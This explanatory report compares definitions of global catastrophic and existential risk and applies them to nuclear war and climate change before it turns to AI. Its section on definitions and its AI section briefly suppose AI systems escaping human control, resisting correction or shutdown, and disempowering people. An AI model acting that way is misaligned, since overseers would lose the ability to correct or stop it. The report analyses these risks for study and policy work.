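# Global catastrophic and existential risk from emerging technologies: AI, synthetic biology and offensive cyber capabilities

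## What do "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" mean?

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm or set back human civilisation across the world, whether or not people recover. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or, in a wider sense common among philosophers, of any permanent destruction of humanity's potential. The standard examples are nuclear war, climate change, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and severe pandemics. Governments, companies and scholars now also use both terms for risks from emerging technologies, whose capabilities are still changing fast and whose effects at scale nobody has yet observed. The survey *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has a chapter on AI in military decision-making alongside chapters on asteroids and ecological collapse.

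This report covers artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology and offensive cyber capabilities. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, defines AI as computer systems that can do things like recognise speech, solve problems, make decisions and learn at or near human level. Synthetic biology is designing and building biological parts, genomes and organisms, or redesigning existing ones. Offensive cyber capabilities are the means to break into, disrupt or destroy computer systems and what they control, such as a bank's records or a regional power grid.

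*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review commissioned by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, found several definitions of each term in use and no general agreement on any of them. The choice of definition can determine whether a new technology is said to pose an existential risk. Suppose that AI systems came to run the world's economies and governments against human wishes, and nobody could any longer correct them or switch them off (researchers call this loss of control), but everyone stayed alive and fed. Many philosophers would call that an existential catastrophe, but it would not be one under the definition in US law.

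### Existential risk

Most academic definitions derive from *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It sorts risks by scope (the size of the group at risk) and intensity (how badly each member would fare), with probability as a separate dimension. Scope and intensity together give six categories, and Bostrom gave an example of each except the last.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
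|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition covers more than extinction because an outcome can be terminal without killing its victims, if they permanently lose the chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. A lifetime prison sentence is terminal in this sense for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people.

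The line between endurable and terminal is therefore permanence. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, along with a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He did not consider a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan existential either, although it might be terminal for the cities hit. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar needlessly high and relegates mass suffering to a lesser class. Bostrom did write that an endurable risk can still be unacceptable and very serious. But he also ranked such disasters lower, writing that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst so far, including both world wars, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

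Bostrom requires very little evidence, however, to call something an existential risk. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because given what people knew at the time, some subjective probability remained. On that reading, a new technology can be an existential risk simply because nobody has yet ruled out the bad outcome. This makes technologies whose effects are mostly still to come easy to classify as existential risks and hard to remove from that category. Bostrom's 2002 list of sudden extinctions, which he called "bangs", already included a badly programmed superintelligence and a genetically engineered pathogen, but no cyberattack.

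His other categories describe worlds in which somebody survives. In a "crunch", human life goes on but humanity never develops into what he called posthumanity. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity develops, but it is only a very small part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things we value. All three categories depend on a view of what humanity ought to become. Sundaram and Mani connect Bostrom's approach to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, and cite as evidence that he counted ageing as a global catastrophic risk. A reader who does not share the aim of a posthuman future might consider a crunch to be ordinary history continuing.

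By 2008 Bostrom had extended the scope axis beyond "global". An existential risk in the later grid is transgenerational, so it affects everyone who could ever live as well as everyone alive now (Torres 2015, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*). In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, also at Oxford, defined existential risks more simply as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". According to *What is existential security?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord holds that this destruction could take the form of extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. Willis and colleagues quote his examples of an environment so damaged that the survivors cannot re-establish civilisation, and a whole world locked under a totalitarian regime.

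The US Congress defines existential risk much more narrowly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definitions are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This excludes collapse and dystopia, even if permanent. Other bodies' definitions fall between those of Congress and Ord. UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a study of biotechnology and AI, covers extinction and the irreversible end of development. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, proposed a definition in 2015 that also includes deaths on such a scale that the survivors could not rebuild society to current living standards.

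| Definition | Extinction | Unrecoverable collapse | Permanent dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ord, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UNDRR | Yes | Yes | Unclear: depends on what "development" means |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sundaram and Mani, working definition | Yes | Yes | No |
| US Act, 2022 | Yes | No | No |

The narrow wording is more practical in one respect, because an agency could in principle recognise extinction, whereas calling a collapse permanent requires a forecast over centuries. Willis and colleagues point out that nobody might know in advance whether a given collapse or dystopia would be unrecoverable. Kemp (2023), who works on climate change, goes further and argues that the existing definitions of "existential" are no use for assessing catastrophic risk. Extinction is also hard to define precisely. Some of the forecasting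 research that Willis and colleagues cite counts any fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, and people disagree about whether descendants who had uploaded their minds to computers would still be humanity. In response, Willis and colleagues kept the Act's term but widened what they measured, adding well-being and the stability of institutions to the number of deaths.

### How large is a global catastrophe?

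Congress set no numerical threshold for global catastrophic risk. The Act covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", a definition that depends on "global" and "civilization", neither of which the Act defines. Another term in the same list, "global catastrophic and existential threats", is broader, covering threats that may cause either the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to civilisation. US law defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States. Read literally, an attack that wrecked the American power grid could therefore be a "global catastrophic and existential threat" without being a global catastrophe. The examples that the U.S. Code lists under the term include pandemics, supervolcanoes and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies".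 It is unclear how Congress chose these examples, as Sundaram and Mani remark.

Scholars have mostly tried to define the size of a global catastrophe with a number. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, their definitions typically differ on severity. The most widely used figure comes from a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with the physicist Milan Ćirković, and it was originally a pair of bounds. As Blong (2021) describes them in *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, an event that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, is not a global catastrophe, but one that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage is, even if some region escapes unharmed. Whether events between these bounds count is left vague.

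Later sources dropped this vagueness. Cernev's *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* (2022), a paper submitted to UNDRR, used a definite threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage. OA-ICC's *The future of global catastrophic risk events from climate change* (2022), a news item from the Ocean Acidification International Coordination Centre, called this the United Nations' definition, which overstates the standing of a contributed paper. It also gave the damage figure in 2022 dollars, although the figure had not changed since 2008. Ten trillion dollars was about a sixth of the world's annual output in 2008 and about a tenth in 2022, so the economic threshold has fallen relative to the world economy.

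Other authors set far higher thresholds. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, writing on biosecurity in 2017, used 100 million deaths. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation used a tenth of the world's population, which today is more than 800 million people. In 2022, Luke Kemp and co-authors proposed a quarter of the population, together with severe disruption of global critical systems such as food. The highest threshold is about 200 times the lowest, so some past disasters qualify only under the lower ones. The casualty counts in recent AI laws are far lower than any of these thresholds.

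| Event | 10 million deaths | 100 million deaths | 10% of humanity | 25% of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 14th century | Yes | On higher estimates | Yes, or close to it | On higher estimates |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | Yes | Only on the highest estimate | No | No |
| COVID-19 | On excess-death estimates | No | No | No |
| Cancer, worldwide | Yes, every year | Over ten years | No | No |

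Whether the 1918 influenza counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold. Sundaram and Mani give 100 million as the highest estimate of its deaths, or 5.4 per cent of the people then alive. It easily meets a threshold of 10 million deaths, only just meets one of 100 million if the highest estimate is right, and falls short of 10 per cent of the world's population. Whether COVID-19 reaches 10 million depends on how deaths are counted. The official tally is about 7 million, the World Health Organization's estimate is 14.9 million for 2020 and 2021, and the top of the range is perhaps 20 million. The Black Death's toll is also disputed. Sundaram and Mani name it as one of the few events above the 10 per cent threshold and say it killed more than half of the world's population, but that figure fits the worst estimates for Europe better than the world as a whole. Other estimates put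 the toll at about a tenth of humanity, which is right at the threshold.

Kemp and his co-authors chose a quarter to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those that people have already lived through. That aim is reasonable, but no recorded event has clearly crossed that threshold, so analysts have no past cases to learn from. Several wars, famines and epidemics have crossed the 10 million threshold.

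Cancer shows a different problem. Willis and colleagues observe that it kills about 10 million people a year, and heart and circulatory disease more than 20 million, yet nobody means to call either a global catastrophe. They infer that the threshold has an unstated condition, which is that the event must be new or external, and must begin suddenly. With this condition, the definition also seems to exclude slow harms. Their example is AI. If companies and governments keep building AI into critical infrastructure, small harms could accumulate over a long time until civilisation broke down, with no clear date for the catastrophe. A count of deaths per event would miss this. The threshold would also miss the ruin of governments or of the general quality of life if few people died and the cost stayed under 10 trillion dollars. Willis and colleagues kept the numerical threshold as one measure among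 several and decided that slow, widespread harm counts.

The economic half of the threshold deserves more attention because a cyberattack could meet it. An attack that froze payments and trade for long enough might do 10 trillion dollars of damage and kill hardly anybody. It would count under this threshold but not under the 100 million, 10 per cent and 25 per cent death thresholds.

### Defining the risks by what stops working

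In *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*, Rickli and Vllasi (2025), of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, object to defining these risks by any number of deaths. They ask whether a disaster that kills 99 million people no longer qualifies as a catastrophe if the threshold is 100 million. They base their own definitions on the military idea of a centre of gravity, which they take to be a function whose loss causes the collapse or death of whatever depends on it. A human being has four: eating, drinking, breathing and sleeping. For them, an existential risk undermines an entity's vital functions and so threatens its existence, while a catastrophic risk disrupts the proper working of its key functions. The entity can be an organisation, a group or an individual.

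This approach would appeal to planners because they don't have to estimate a death toll before deciding what to protect. A hospital's managers, for example, can list what it cannot do without (electricity, oxygen, staff, access to patient records) and ask how an attacker or an accident could take each one away. In this sense, a cyberattack that locks the records for a week is catastrophic, and one that closes the hospital for good is existential. From the list, they can see what to protect and where to build resilience, which Rickli and Vllasi define as the ability to absorb shocks and go on functioning. The approach also covers slow harms, since a function can fail gradually.

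The 99 million objection is weaker than it looks, however. Any threshold on a continuous quantity separates nearly identical cases, as speed limits and voting ages do, and Bostrom and Ćirković had avoided even that by leaving the middle of the range vague. The functional definition also needs a threshold, because somebody has to decide how much disruption, over how many days, counts as a catastrophe. Its distinction between vital and key functions is also hard to maintain. Vital functions are those an entity needs to survive, and key functions are those whose loss would lead to its collapse, which is nearly the same thing.

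The larger problem is the word "entity". Rickli and Vllasi's definition keeps the intensity dimension of Bostrom's grid but drops scope, so a fatal illness becomes an existential risk to the patient, and a new competitor becomes one to a firm. People do talk this way, and Sundaram and Mani had trouble searching the academic literature partly because of papers about "existential risks" to particular industries. But a term that covers both the closure of a hospital and human extinction cannot help a government decide which of them needs an international response. Rickli and Vllasi seem to recognize this problem. A page after offering the functional definition, they describe existential risks as threats of the extinction of intelligent life, or of a permanent and drastic fall in its quality, and treat them as a subset of global catastrophic risks, which is more or less Bostrom's view.

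A definition can refer to both system functions and humanity. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh proposed in 2014 that a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. Sundaram and Mani think this is more meaningful than death counts, though it doesn't address long-term effects. In 2017, specialists in biological risk gave a related definition of a global catastrophic biological risk as one that could lead to sudden and widespread disaster beyond the collective capability of governments and the private sector to control. Both definitions have the weakness of lacking a numerical threshold, so two careful analysts could disagree about whether an event qualified, even afterwards. They are probably still worth using for technologies that may do their damage through failing systems as much as through direct killing,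 with death counts as a rough guide to scale.

### Systemic risk, risk factors and collapse

Three related ideas are often confused with global catastrophic and existential risk. The first is systemic risk, the risk that one component's failure spreads through connected systems, however much harm results. In March 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade, but this came nowhere near a global catastrophe. Global catastrophes presumably spread through systems too, as Willis and colleagues assume. Sundaram and Mani summarise a scheme by Shahar Avin and co-authors that divides the path to catastrophe into a failure to prevent or limit the event, a mechanism that spreads the harm around the world, and a critical system that it damages. For an asteroid strike, whose crater is local, these are the lack of any means to deflect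 the asteroid or reduce the impact, the dust cloud, and the food supply once dust has blocked the sunlight.

A risk factor does not itself cause a catastrophe but makes one more likely or harder to survive. Ord popularised the idea, and his main example is war between great powers, which might kill far fewer than everyone but would speed up weapons programmes and wreck the cooperation that keeps other dangers in check. A technology can be both a risk factor and a direct source of catastrophe. Willis and colleagues list the amplification of risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change among the most significant consequences of AI, along with the possibility that AI disempowers people directly.

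UNDRR has a similar concept, named in the title of its briefing paper *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023). *What could go wrong?*, an essay on the newsletter Existential Crunch, describes these as hazards that, combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures, could set off a cascade with a global catastrophic or existential outcome. In a 2018 framework that Sundaram and Mani describe, risk is hazard multiplied by vulnerability, and an extreme value of either can make the result existential, so a moderate shock to a very vulnerable world could be worse than a severe shock to a resilient one.

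Civilisation collapse links the two concepts, because a global catastrophe can cause a collapse and a collapse can lead to extinction. Willis and colleagues take collapse to mean a fairly rapid social and political disintegration with a significant loss of stability, usually together with mass death, economic decline and the break-up of governments. A collapse might lead to extinction by leaving people unable to deal with a later danger, such as an asteroid that a working civilisation would have deflected, or by leaving survivors with nuclear materials or pathogens. In a sequence Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel sketched in 2013, crucial global institutions fail, which brings starvation and uncontrolled disease. The technological base is lost, the remaining people retreat into separate enclaves, and natural disasters kill the groups that are too small to adapt.

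Nobody knows whether humanity would recover from a collapse. Willis and colleagues describe the processes of recovery as poorly understood, but note that Bostrom and Ord have both argued that humanity could recover. If it did, the collapse would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If the survivors never rebuilt, the collapse would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, but under the US Act it would become one only when the last survivor died.

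## What were the two concepts built to describe, and how well do nuclear war and climate change fit them?

Nuclear weapons first led scientists and philosophers to think seriously about people causing their own extinction. But when Bostrom set out the idea of existential risk in 2002, he was mainly worried about technologies that did not exist yet, and he put climate change last on his list of possible sudden extinctions. The common account, in which scholars made the two concepts for nuclear war and climate change and others later stretched them to cover AI and biotechnology, is therefore only partly right.

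### From the hydrogen bomb to existential risk

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Albert Einstein and nine other scientists had signed. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, chiefly through radioactive dust spreading far beyond the targets, though they admitted that nobody knew how far. They wrote that experts' views did not seem to depend on their politics, and that those who knew most were the gloomiest. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers that followed a workshop in Stockholm that June.

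The journalist Jonathan Schell turned the warning into a moral argument in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He conceded that a nuclear war might not kill everyone, but argued that people have no right to gamble with extinction because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. They should therefore treat the possibility as if it were a certainty. He also distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from the loss of everyone who would have been born later.

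Nuclear winter gave the argument a new physical mechanism. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, recounts how, in the early 1980s, a group including the astronomer Carl Sagan modelled a war between the superpowers. In their model, smoke and soot from burning cities would absorb sunlight, heat the surrounding air and so stay aloft for years, leaving the ground dark at noon and freezing in summer. Later studies found less extreme but still catastrophic cooling. Sagan concluded that even a successful first strike would ruin the country that launched it. In *Foreign Affairs* he also estimated that, counting future generations, extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. The physicist Edward Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a propagandist. Teller did not deny that cooling might happen, but said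 that too much was uncertain to know.

In his paper, Bostrom counted all-out nuclear war as an existential risk partly because nobody can be sure that it wouldn't exterminate humanity, which is close to Schell's reasoning. But he ranked the risks of sudden extinction roughly by probability, as a starting point for discussion, and put nuclear war second, behind the deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth and an engineered pathogen fifth. Runaway global warming, of the kind that may have happened on Venus, came eleventh and last, and he classed moderate warming as endurable, along with economic recessions. He called nuclear war and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to the existential risks of the 21st century. The 2008 book that gave global catastrophic risk its most widely used threshold also had chapters on AI, biotechnology and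 nanotechnology, as well as nuclear war and climate change.

Bostrom listed these technologies himself, so the concepts were not stretched to fit them later. A better criticism is that he listed them when there was very little evidence about them. His main example for the pathogen was an accidental result with a mouse virus, and his example for superintelligence was a thought experiment about a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. Scientists had studied nuclear war for decades by then, so it is the better case for learning what good evidence of a global catastrophe looks like.

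### Nuclear war: direct deaths and famine

Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who worked with Sagan on the original nuclear winter study, roughly compares the causes of death in a nuclear war in the abstract of a Stanford lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026). Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as radioactive fallout. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, mostly by ending agriculture. Toon considers deaths from blast, burns and prompt radiation fairly easy to calculate, and environmental deaths hard to predict.

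The best-known estimate of the famine comes from a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues, which *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes as its starting point. Xia's team began with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, and worked forward:

1. A climate model gave the changes in temperature, sunlight and rain over about 15 years.
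2. A crop model turned these into harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a fishery model did the same for the marine catch.
3. The team assumed that countries would use up their stored food in the first year and that all international trade in food would stop.
4. Each country then gave 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as its own food could support, and nothing to the rest.

The table shows the results for the second year after the war, if countries fed half of their livestock grain to people instead. The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war whose targets include the United States, Russia, China and several US allies. The percentages are of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied.

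| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food | Share without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
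| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

Each of these wars passes the threshold of 10 million deaths even without the famine. The largest directly kills only about 5 per cent of humanity, so none reaches a threshold of 10 per cent unless famine deaths are included. Whether nuclear war counts as a global catastrophe under the stricter definitions therefore depends on how far one trusts the famine model.

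The model is most doubtful for the smallest war. Crop calories fall by about 7 per cent over the first five years, a bigger drop than any in the UN's records, which go back to 1961, but there would still be enough food for everyone if countries shared it evenly. The 255 million deaths in the table come from the assumption that trade stops, so they are a poor measure of the effect of soot. The same rules applied to the normal harvests of 2010 would leave about 5 per cent of people, or some 350 million, without food. The war figure is lower only because people in that scenario eat some of the animals' grain.

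The assumption about trade matters much less at the high end, with 150 million tonnes of soot. Crop calories fall by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years and average temperatures over farmland fall by almost 15 °C, so no way of sharing food could feed everyone. With 47 million tonnes, the world could just about be fed if food were shared perfectly, households wasted none and all livestock feed went to people, though it is hard to imagine governments managing this after a nuclear war.

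Xia's team left out several factors that would change the totals in both directions. Farmers could switch to crops that tolerate cold, and people could eat seaweed or protein grown by microbes. But the review on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that countries hit by nuclear weapons would lose much of their industry, including fertiliser and pesticide production, so harvests would fall further than they would from the change in climate alone. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), adds water, power and finance to the systems that could fail far from any explosion.

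Even the worst scenario leaves more than a billion people with food. That is a global catastrophe by any definition, but it would be existential only if the survivors later died out or, in the wider sense, never recovered.

### How much soot would there be?

The famine figures all depend on soot reaching the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out, and scientists disagree about whether it would get there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two main research groups. The group from universities and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research predicts a nuclear winter after a war between India and Pakistan, while the group from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory predicts none.

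In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos used the same hypothetical war as the university group, with 50 bombs of 15 kilotons on each side, but simulated the fires instead of assuming how much soot they would send up. In their simulation, the fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, and the vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather removes it quickly. When they instead put 5 million tonnes directly into the upper troposphere, at 9 to 13 kilometres, their climate model gave cooling similar to that in earlier studies. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how cities burn, and much less about how the climate responds to soot.

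The climate scientist Alan Robock, of the university group, and his co-authors replied that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a run, and left out the heat that clouds release as they form, which would carry soot higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel, and defended the wind speed and the length of the run. They agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research and conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, a fire that draws in air from all sides and drives a tall column of smoke. But they argued that a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities built mostly of concrete.

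*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a 2020 study from Livermore, suggests that both groups could be right about different cities. If the fires burn 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, rain soon removes the soot and the average climate does not change. If they burn 16 grams, and 100 such fires behave like past urban firestorms, soot reaches the stratosphere and the surface cools. The effect lasts about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

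Ross argues that the disagreement has followed institutional lines since the 1980s, with university scientists finding severe cooling and scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy, playing it down. The pattern is real, and a sad contrast with what Russell and Einstein reported in 1955. But it is a weak guide to who is right, since scientists at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found cooling when they assumed enough fuel.

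In 2021 Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The report mostly describes what remains unknown. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded fallout. It traced the effects of a war from the choice of targets through fires, smoke, climate and harvests to society, and noted that uncertainty accumulates at every step. It found the largest gaps in knowledge about the fires and their smoke, and about how people would respond. It also thought that some earlier studies had assumed unrealistically large wars, because military planners would probably use only about half of an arsenal. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's.

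The committee proposed that several modelling groups run the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. In October 2026, Toon complained in a piece carried by CISAC that no federal agency had set up a research programme. New papers keep appearing, but many of them assume an amount of soot, so they can't settle how much a war would produce. Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues modelled a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. They assumed 5 million tonnes of soot and found that the northern hemisphere would cool by about 1 °C in the first year, with effects lasting about six years, according to Piacente's *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (2026). *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) likewise estimates extra deaths from skin cancer for 5 and 150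 million tonnes. A better answer may come from a UN scientific panel that will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The UN last did a study of this kind in 1988.

### Climate change and its extremes

The likelihoods are much better understood for climate change than for nuclear war, up to a point. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3 °C, with at least a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 5 °C. That leaves up to a 10 per cent chance that it lies outside this range, including some chance that it exceeds 5 °C. But how much carbon dioxide builds up depends on what people do. On the IPCC's highest emissions path, the world warms by 3.3 to 5.7 °C by the end of the century. Under the policies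 in force in 2025, the UN Environment Programme expected about 2.8 °C. The IPCC gives no probabilities for the emissions paths themselves, so estimating the overall chance of, say, 6 °C of warming also requires a political forecast.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that such small chances could dominate the economic case for cutting emissions. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In the standard formula its value is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much when consumption falls to 1 per cent. To find the expected value of protection, economists multiply these values by their probabilities and add them up.

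The sum is finite if the probability of ruin falls fast enough as the ruin gets worse. If y is the logarithm of future consumption, the value of an extra unit is e^(−ηy). When y follows a bell curve whose width is known, the sum is finite. But people have to estimate the width from limited data, and Weitzman showed that y then follows a distribution with "fat tails", in which the probability of extreme losses falls only as a power of their size. The value of an extra unit rises exponentially with the size of the loss, so the sum grows without limit. Taken literally, this result means society should give up almost anything today for one guaranteed unit of consumption after a climate disaster. Weitzman did not take it literally. He proposed a cap representing the value of civilisation's survival, and pointed out that the answer then depends mostly on the cap, which nobody knows how to estimate.

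William Nordhaus, whose models Weitzman was criticising, replied that the result holds only under special conditions, including that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People do not behave as if it did, since they accept small risks of death every day. He also objected that the same reasoning would require unlimited spending against every other disaster with a fat tail. Robert Pindyck, another economist, showed that once there is a limit on the value of an extra unit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more. These replies seem right about the infinite result, but they do not refute Weitzman's more modest point that a cost-benefit analysis can depend almost entirely on outcomes nobody has data about. That point would apply just as well to a technology with no track record.

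*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers know too little about the worst cases of climate change, including whether it could cause the collapse of societies worldwide or human extinction. It calls for research on how warming might cause mass deaths and set off wars, financial crises and political breakdown. *Considering catastrophe*, a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, mentions new disease outbreaks as people and wildlife move, and tipping points such as the release of methane from thawing permafrost. In a University of Cambridge press release about the paper, also titled *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp compares this work with research on nuclear winter, which he says made people take disarmament more seriously.

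The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. disagrees that researchers neglect extreme climate change. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* (2022), he counted about 20 studies a day that used the most extreme emissions scenarios, and found that these scenarios dominated the IPCC's reports on impacts. But a study can estimate maize yields under very high emissions without examining famine, war or collapse. Pielke is probably right that climate scientists use extreme scenarios too much as inputs, and Kemp's group is probably right that hardly anybody studies what would happen to societies under them.

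On present evidence, climate change fits the two concepts less neatly than nuclear war. Burning fossil fuels almost certainly cannot cause the runaway warming that would make Earth like Venus, the only climate scenario on Bostrom's list of sudden extinctions. The World Health Organization expects about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from hunger, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. At that rate, it would take 40 years to reach the threshold of 10 million deaths, and the total could pass it without any single catastrophic event. Climate change may do more damage as a risk factor, by making war and famine more likely.

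### Five tests

Comparing nuclear war with climate change suggests five questions to ask of any technology.

Nuclear war falls short of the stricter thresholds if the famine is not counted, so anyone describing its scale has to specify which effects they include.

The mechanisms by which nuclear war and climate change could cause catastrophe are only partly understood. Physicists can calculate the blast of a bomb, and chemists and physicists can explain why carbon dioxide warms the planet. In both cases, scientists cannot trace the whole path from physical damage to the collapse of society, and for nuclear war the uncertainty begins with the fires.

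Nuclear war and climate change differ in how many actors could cause them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia own about 90 per cent of them, so a few governments could prevent a very large war. Climate change has billions of contributors, none of whom could cause it alone.

Nuclear weapons have been used in one war, in 1945, and there have also been a number of false alarms and crises. Forecasters have estimated the likelihood of nuclear war from this record, but there is no agreed probability.

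Soot from a nuclear war would leave the stratosphere within about 15 years, whereas much of the warming from carbon dioxide will last for many centuries. Society might still find it harder to recover from a nuclear war than from climate change. Bostrom worried that survivors would lack the easily mined coal, oil and metals that earlier generations used to industrialise, though he thought surviving records of technology would help.

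| Test | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| How bad can it get? | Up to 360 million direct deaths, and billions if the famine models are right | Millions of deaths over decades; researchers have barely studied the worst cases |
| How well do people understand the mechanism? | Blast well, soot poorly | Warming well, social collapse poorly |
| How many actors could cause it? | Nine states | Nobody alone |
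| What evidence bears on likelihood? | One war and some near misses; no agreed probability | Good estimates of warming for a given level of emissions |
| Could people recover? | The climate would, society might not | Warming lasts for centuries, but its slow pace leaves time to adapt |

Neither nuclear war nor climate change does well on all five. So it would be unreasonable to dismiss a new technology only because nobody can put a probability on the catastrophe, since that would rule out nuclear war too. Nuclear war still counts as a catastrophic risk because the weapons exist, their direct effects are known, and several governments could use them today. A technology with no agreed probability needs comparable evidence, such as a demonstrated capability or a mechanism that experts can check step by step.

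## Is AI a global catastrophic or existential risk?

AI is a credible global catastrophic risk, mainly because it could make disasters that are already possible more likely. The case for calling it an existential risk is weaker, because it depends on long chains of events and researchers have so far observed only the first links. Much of the public argument also mixes up three routes to disaster that need different evidence:

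- People use AI as a tool, and it makes some other catastrophe likelier or worse.
- People lose control of capable AI systems.
- Growing dependence on AI slowly erodes the institutions that societies need to get through a crisis.

### AI as a tool

AI can cause harm as a tool while doing what its user asks. A model might help a poorly trained person with a difficult step in making a pathogen, or find flaws in software faster than anyone can repair them. The severity of the outcome depends on the pathogen or the attack, but AI changes how many people could cause it, so in Ord's terms it is a risk factor. People who distrust most warnings about AI tend to accept this. Two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, writing in Breakthrough Journal, think the AI safety debate focuses far too much on extinction, but they agree that governments, criminals and other groups could do terrible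 damage with software that has no autonomy.

### A worked pathway: AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command is the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. AI is attractive here because the sensors produce more data than officers can read, and there is very little time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, so a president might have only minutes to decide. AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if no government ever let a machine order a launch:

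1. A military uses AI to interpret warning data or to recommend responses.
2. During a crisis, the system mistakes something harmless for an attack.
3. Officers and political leaders have no time to check, or see no reason to.
4. A leader orders a strike, and the other side retaliates.
5. Burning cities, soot and the end of trade cause a famine.

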